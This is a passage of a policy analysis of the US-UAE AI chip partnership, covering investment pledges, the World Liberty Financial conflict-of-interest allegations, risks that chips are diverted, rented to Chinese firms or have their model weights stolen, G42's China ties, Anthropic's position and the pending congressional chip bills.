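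Aligned is a good test of the matching promise. MGX bought the company together with a group led by BlackRock, the American asset manager, when it already had more than five gigawatts of capacity operating or planned across the Americas. The UAE could therefore claim to have matched its entire campus with one purchase, even though the purchase by itself added no computing power to the United States. Only the Emirati share of construction that Aligned would not have paid for under its old owners should count.

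Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state clean-energy company, has finished building a $950 million solar and battery storage project in the US, according to The National's *Masdar completes $950m solar and battery storage project in US* (2026). It wants up to 25 gigawatts of American capacity by 2030. This spending fits the $1.4 trillion investment pledge, but not the promise about data centres.

*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that funds in the region might invest in OpenAI, but the talks had not yet led to a deal. If a fund buys new shares from OpenAI, the company can spend the cash on data centres, in the United States or elsewhere. If the fund buys shares from an existing holder, the money goes to the seller instead.

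For any further announcement, it helps to find out when the investor first committed the money, how much of it is Emirati, how much the investor has paid, and how many megawatts it will add beyond those already planned. A headline total doesn't include these details. At an even pace, the UAE would have invested about $230 billion of the $1.4 trillion by the end of November 2026. These four investments total far less, even if the UAE gets credit for every dollar. Other Emirati investments no doubt count towards the pledge, but it is up to the two governments to list them.

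### The Trump family's company

Some Emirati money went to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family partly owned and had helped to launch in 2024. On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The parties had signed the agreement in January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration.

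On 1 May 2025 one of World Liberty's founders announced that MGX would use the company's new stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to always be worth a fixed amount, in this case one dollar. The issuer takes in real dollars, invests them safely and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use. Trump announced the AI partnership in Abu Dhabi two weeks after the USD1 announcement.

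The July 2026 rule included a sentence favouring MGX. Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called it a "corrupt deal". She said Trump's financial disclosure showed he had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake. Warren demanded that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. She and other Senate Democrats also asked for hearings on whether Emirati investments in World Liberty had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they could not force witnesses to testify.

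After the Journal's report, World Liberty said Trump had no involvement in the sale of the stake and that the sale gave nobody influence over policy. The White House says there is no conflict of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Trump told reporters he did not know about the investment and his sons were handling the business. Commerce justified the July rule by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American operations, including the war against Iran.

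If the Journal's account is right, it is enough to establish a conflict of interest, because the president's family received money from a man whose companies needed decisions from the president's administration. Proving an exchange of favours would also require evidence that officials gave the UAE something because of the payments.

The dates alone can't prove that. The UAE had wanted more chips since 2023, and Microsoft was already bringing some in under Biden. Trump's administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule for every country and approved as many chips for a Saudi company as for G42. This suggests a general policy of selling more chips to the Gulf. The sentence on MGX is harder to explain that way, because BIS gave no other company the same promise. But the rule's text contains no evidence that World Liberty played any part.

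The most useful records would be the drafts of the rule and the messages about them, which could show who asked for the MGX sentence, when, and whether that person knew about the stake. An independent valuation of World Liberty in January 2025 could show whether $500 million was a commercial price, and MGX's papers might explain why it paid Binance in a new stablecoin instead of dollars. If BIS had refused similar treatment to investment funds with comparable security records and no ties to the Trump family, it would be much harder to put MGX's treatment down to coincidence.

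## How to judge whether the deal weakens American export controls

The chip controls exist mainly to limit the computing power available to China. The deal could undermine them in four ways: someone could move chips out of the UAE, Chinese companies could rent them there, thieves could copy model weights or customer data from the campus, or the UAE could use the computing power against American interests. Each risk needs its own safeguard. For example, inspectors can't find out who is using the servers by counting them.

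### Chips that leave the country

A source told Reuters in February 2025 of organised chip smuggling to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL. No public evidence appears to connect the reported smuggling with G42's or Microsoft's data centres.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that smuggling from a known data centre would be hard to hide. The servers come in eight-foot, two-ton racks, so an inspector can count them. The first 200 megawatts of the campus would hold about 1,400 racks, which a small team could count in a few days. But each rack has 18 removable trays with four chips apiece, so the team would also need to check serial numbers. Counting racks at the data centre also doesn't protect chips in transit or held by resellers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Faisal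 (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

It is less clear who would do the counting. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it has an "Export Control Officer presence" in the UAE, meaning officials who can visit buyers and check on goods, but it did not say how many there are. Soon after the 2025 deal, CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* described the agency as understaffed and underfunded. Under the July 2026 rule, BIS also can no longer use licence conditions to require an approved recipient to report on its chips or admit inspectors. BIS expects the rule to reduce applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application could cover tens of thousands of chips.

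The main Emirati safeguard is the audited "Regulated Technology Environment" that Al Otaiba described. G42 and Core42 use the same name for their own compliance system. Neither government appears to have named the auditors or published any audit results, so outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguard works.

Nvidia may end up knowing more about the chips than either government. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must adopt software that can track processors for American audits. It is unclear whether Core42 counts as a neocloud. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects Nvidia to pay more attention to end-use checks in the Gulf after recent turmoil in its leadership, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026).

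Diversion would show up as missing serial numbers, chips that stop reporting to the tracking software, or hardware found in China that records show was delivered to the UAE. The best evidence against it would be an independent audit that accounts for the chips delivered.

### Chinese customers who rent them

Renting chips remotely is easier than smuggling them, because the chips never leave the data centre. In August 2026, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because BIS had imposed those limits through licences that exporters no longer needed. The November rule addresses much of this criticism by setting a threshold of about 760 H100s for Chinese-owned customers. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed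 and written the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

The threshold still allows substantial model training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 758 chips, that run would take about five months. V3 was among the best Chinese models at the time, but today's leading models need far more computing. Chinese companies could also rent just under the limit from each of several data centres, as long as those were not networked to work as one.

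Enforcement depends on what the exporter and the operator know about the customers. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't ignore warning signs. But a Chinese developer could rent computing power through a reseller or a company whose owner is non-Chinese on paper. KSL notes that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate in the UAE. This means Chinese technology companies have local staff and business contacts, though it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

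Defenders of the deal reply that American companies will run much of the capacity and have their own reasons to check customers. That is a fair point about OpenAI's and Microsoft's halls, but Chavez found that Gulf AI projects vary widely in how much operational control the American side keeps. The draft deal Reuters described reserved four-fifths of the chips for American companies. The July rule contains no such split, so Core42 could become a much larger part of the market.

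Evidence of a breach would be in customer contracts, payments and usage records, which outsiders can't see. An auditor would need to trace customers, including those of any reseller, to their ultimate owners.

### Weights and data copied from the campus

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and the owner may never notice. If OpenAI runs its models in Abu Dhabi, it will normally have to store their weights there, along with data that customers send to the models.

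The AI Diffusion Rule contained the first American export control on model weights. It would have required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, subject to exceptions. BIS shelved this control with the rest of the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the classification for model weights from the regulations, as Morrison Foerster explains. The repeal changed little in practice because the control was already shelved. A licence requirement would have let BIS set security standards before a company put its best model in Abu Dhabi, though it would not have stopped a hacker. The government would now need a new rule to set such standards. Writing about the July rule, Leber and colleagues say the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which may make it harder to protect weights from theft.

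The known safeguards are the companies' own security and the physical and cybersecurity rules that Al Otaiba described. Microsoft's contract with G42 is a further safeguard for Microsoft's cloud, but it doesn't cover Stargate UAE. Encryption protects stored files well, but a machine has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so people with physical access to the servers are a particular worry. G42 owns the buildings, and its staff live under a government whose security chief also chairs G42.

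Intrusion logs, an intelligence report or a rival's suspiciously similar model might reveal a breach, possibly years later. Asking developers beforehand which models they keep on the campus and whether independent testers have tried to steal them is more practical. A company that serves Gulf customers with an older model would lose less if that model were stolen.

### What the UAE itself might do

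The Emirati government, including its armed forces, is approved to receive any number of chips. Some American restrictions on weapons-related uses still apply, and the American cloud companies have their own terms of service, but no published part of the deal forbids the UAE from using the chips for domestic surveillance or in a foreign war. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was using ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, to spy on its users. The app's makers denied it.

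The most serious human rights objection concerns Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023, and the US government determined in January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide. A UN panel of experts had described allegations that the UAE was flying weapons to the RSF through Chad as credible. The UAE denies arming either side. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

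Critics say a government that helps the RSF should not receive some of the world's most powerful technology. The allegations also bear on export controls more directly, because they are about diversion. In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese-made bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. In January 2025 two Democrats in Congress, Chris Van Hollen and Sara Jacobs, said the UAE was still arming the RSF after assuring the Biden administration that it was not. If they are right, Emirati assurances are unreliable without inspection. There is no public evidence that American AI chips have played any part in Sudan's war, but military computing is secret, and journalists or UN investigators might find its effects long before they could trace the servers.

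### G42's record with China

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 related companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters generally can't supply without a licence. He cited G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and the business ties of its chief executive, Peng Xiao. G42 rejected the allegations, and Commerce did not list it. Microsoft made its investment three months after Gallagher's request.

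Some of G42's Chinese ties are undisputed. It had built data centres with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm, 42XFund, held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). G42 has since given up both, but press reports in 2024 said that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over the fund. The sale may have removed Chinese investments from G42's accounts without ending Tahnoon's exposure to Chinese technology.

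In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a more serious allegation. A 2022 American intelligence assessment had concluded that G42 had given technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. G42 called this "false and defamatory". The assessment is not public, so outsiders can't weigh the evidence behind it. It also predates the removal of the Huawei equipment. If it is accurate, though, G42 transferred technology that helped China's military, and replacing Chinese servers would not be enough to fix that problem.

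The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases for security risks, reviewed G42's stake in Cerebras, a Californian maker of very large AI chips. G42 accounted for 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, and had agreed to buy more of its shares by the time Cerebras filed to go public that September. The companies changed G42's shares to a non-voting class, and the committee cleared the investment in March 2025. The clearance suggests that the committee considered the risks of a passive stake manageable. It doesn't settle whether G42 can be trusted with chips, because the committee was reviewing an investment in an American company.

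The record supports both sides of the argument. G42 changed its suppliers when Washington could withhold something the company wanted, which is a reason to think conditions work and to worry when Washington gives them up.

### Did Washington give up too much?

Leber and colleagues argue that the United States gave away control over computing power, potentially one of its most valuable assets, for unclear returns. They found no new Emirati security commitments in July 2026 and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The main return they identify is a reported promise that G42 will "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". Majority American ownership would give Washington more oversight, and G42 has a reason to deliver it because its approval ends in April 2027. But the government agencies' approval has no end date, so they don't face the same pressure.

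The administration argues that export controls reduce American companies' revenue and market share, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*. The paper contrasts Nvidia's $17 billion of annual sales in China with more than $61 billion in the United States. Officials also say that countries refused American chips will buy Chinese ones.

In 2025 China could not have supplied the UAE with nearly as many AI chips as the United States could. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* notes that Malaysia's announced deployment of Huawei AI chips, the first outside China, involved only 3,000. It cites an estimate that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had produced about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which were less advanced than Nvidia's latest. The draft deal would have sent the UAE up to 500,000 Nvidia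 chips a year. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concludes that Washington could demand conditions because the UAE had no alternative supplier. Chinese production has probably grown since, and Chinese chips can run many useful models, so the argument for selling has become somewhat stronger, though it still supports selling with conditions.

Critics also object that American data centres can't use chips sent to Abu Dhabi. The 35,000 chips authorised for G42 in 2025 are a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells each year, and some American sites are short of electricity, so the loss would be slight. At 500,000 chips a year, the loss would matter much more if Nvidia could not meet American demand. American companies would use a large share of the campus, but their computers would still be under Emirati jurisdiction and within range of Iranian missiles.

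Core42 claims in Combs that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security. That could turn out to be true if companies maintain costly safeguards to keep their approval. BIS would have to check on them and be willing to withdraw a company's approval, and it has not yet had to show that it will do either.

A chip supplier has the most influence before delivery, because afterwards it can only withhold the next shipment, repairs or software. Requiring licences renews that influence with every order, while an open-ended exemption gives most of it away. Al Otaiba compared the partnership to the UAE's civil nuclear programme, which also uses American technology. That programme rests on a published 2009 agreement in which the UAE gave up uranium enrichment, and international inspectors check its nuclear material. The AI deal has no published equivalent of that agreement or those inspections.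 Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment, so any weakness in the UAE's terms could spread to other deals.

### Anthropic's objection, and its investors

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has opposed putting the largest AI data centres in the Gulf while accepting Gulf money. In July 2025, *Wired* published a leaked staff memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei conceded that this would probably enrich "dictators", and wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". He still opposed large training clusters in the region, because authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

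Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX co-led its $30 billion round in February 2026. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that undemocratic governments could seize data centres on their territory, but considered this a smaller danger than China's own AI development.

The distinction between money and chips is reasonable, since a minority shareholder can't seize a data centre. But MGX and G42 have the same chairman, and the memo acknowledged that investors could gain soft power by holding out the prospect of future funding. Anthropic is not on the list of eight American companies that BIS approved for the UAE, although it rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all on the list.

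### What Congress could change

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills are aimed at China, but two of them could directly affect the UAE.

| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on the UAE |
|---|---|---|
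| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restricts Chinese remote access to chips overseas; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Could put limits on Chinese tenants into law, so that BIS could not drop them by itself |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking, inventory checks or similar measures for exported AI chips | Would add a check on chips that approved recipients receive without a licence |
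| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chip-making machines for China | No direct effect, but would make it harder for China to offer the UAE an alternative |

The 30-day window may do little about the UAE, because Congress can't block a licence if none is required. The Chip Security Act would matter more. The version that a House committee passed in March covers chips sent to any foreign country, but it gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, so the first Abu Dhabi halls could fill up before it applies. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits the bill allows are "periodic" and need not be random. An operator that knows the date of an audit can hide a problem before the inspectors arrive.

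Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported this as the first sign of his support, and Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill, but by 4 December they had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to strip a similar measure from that year's defence bill.
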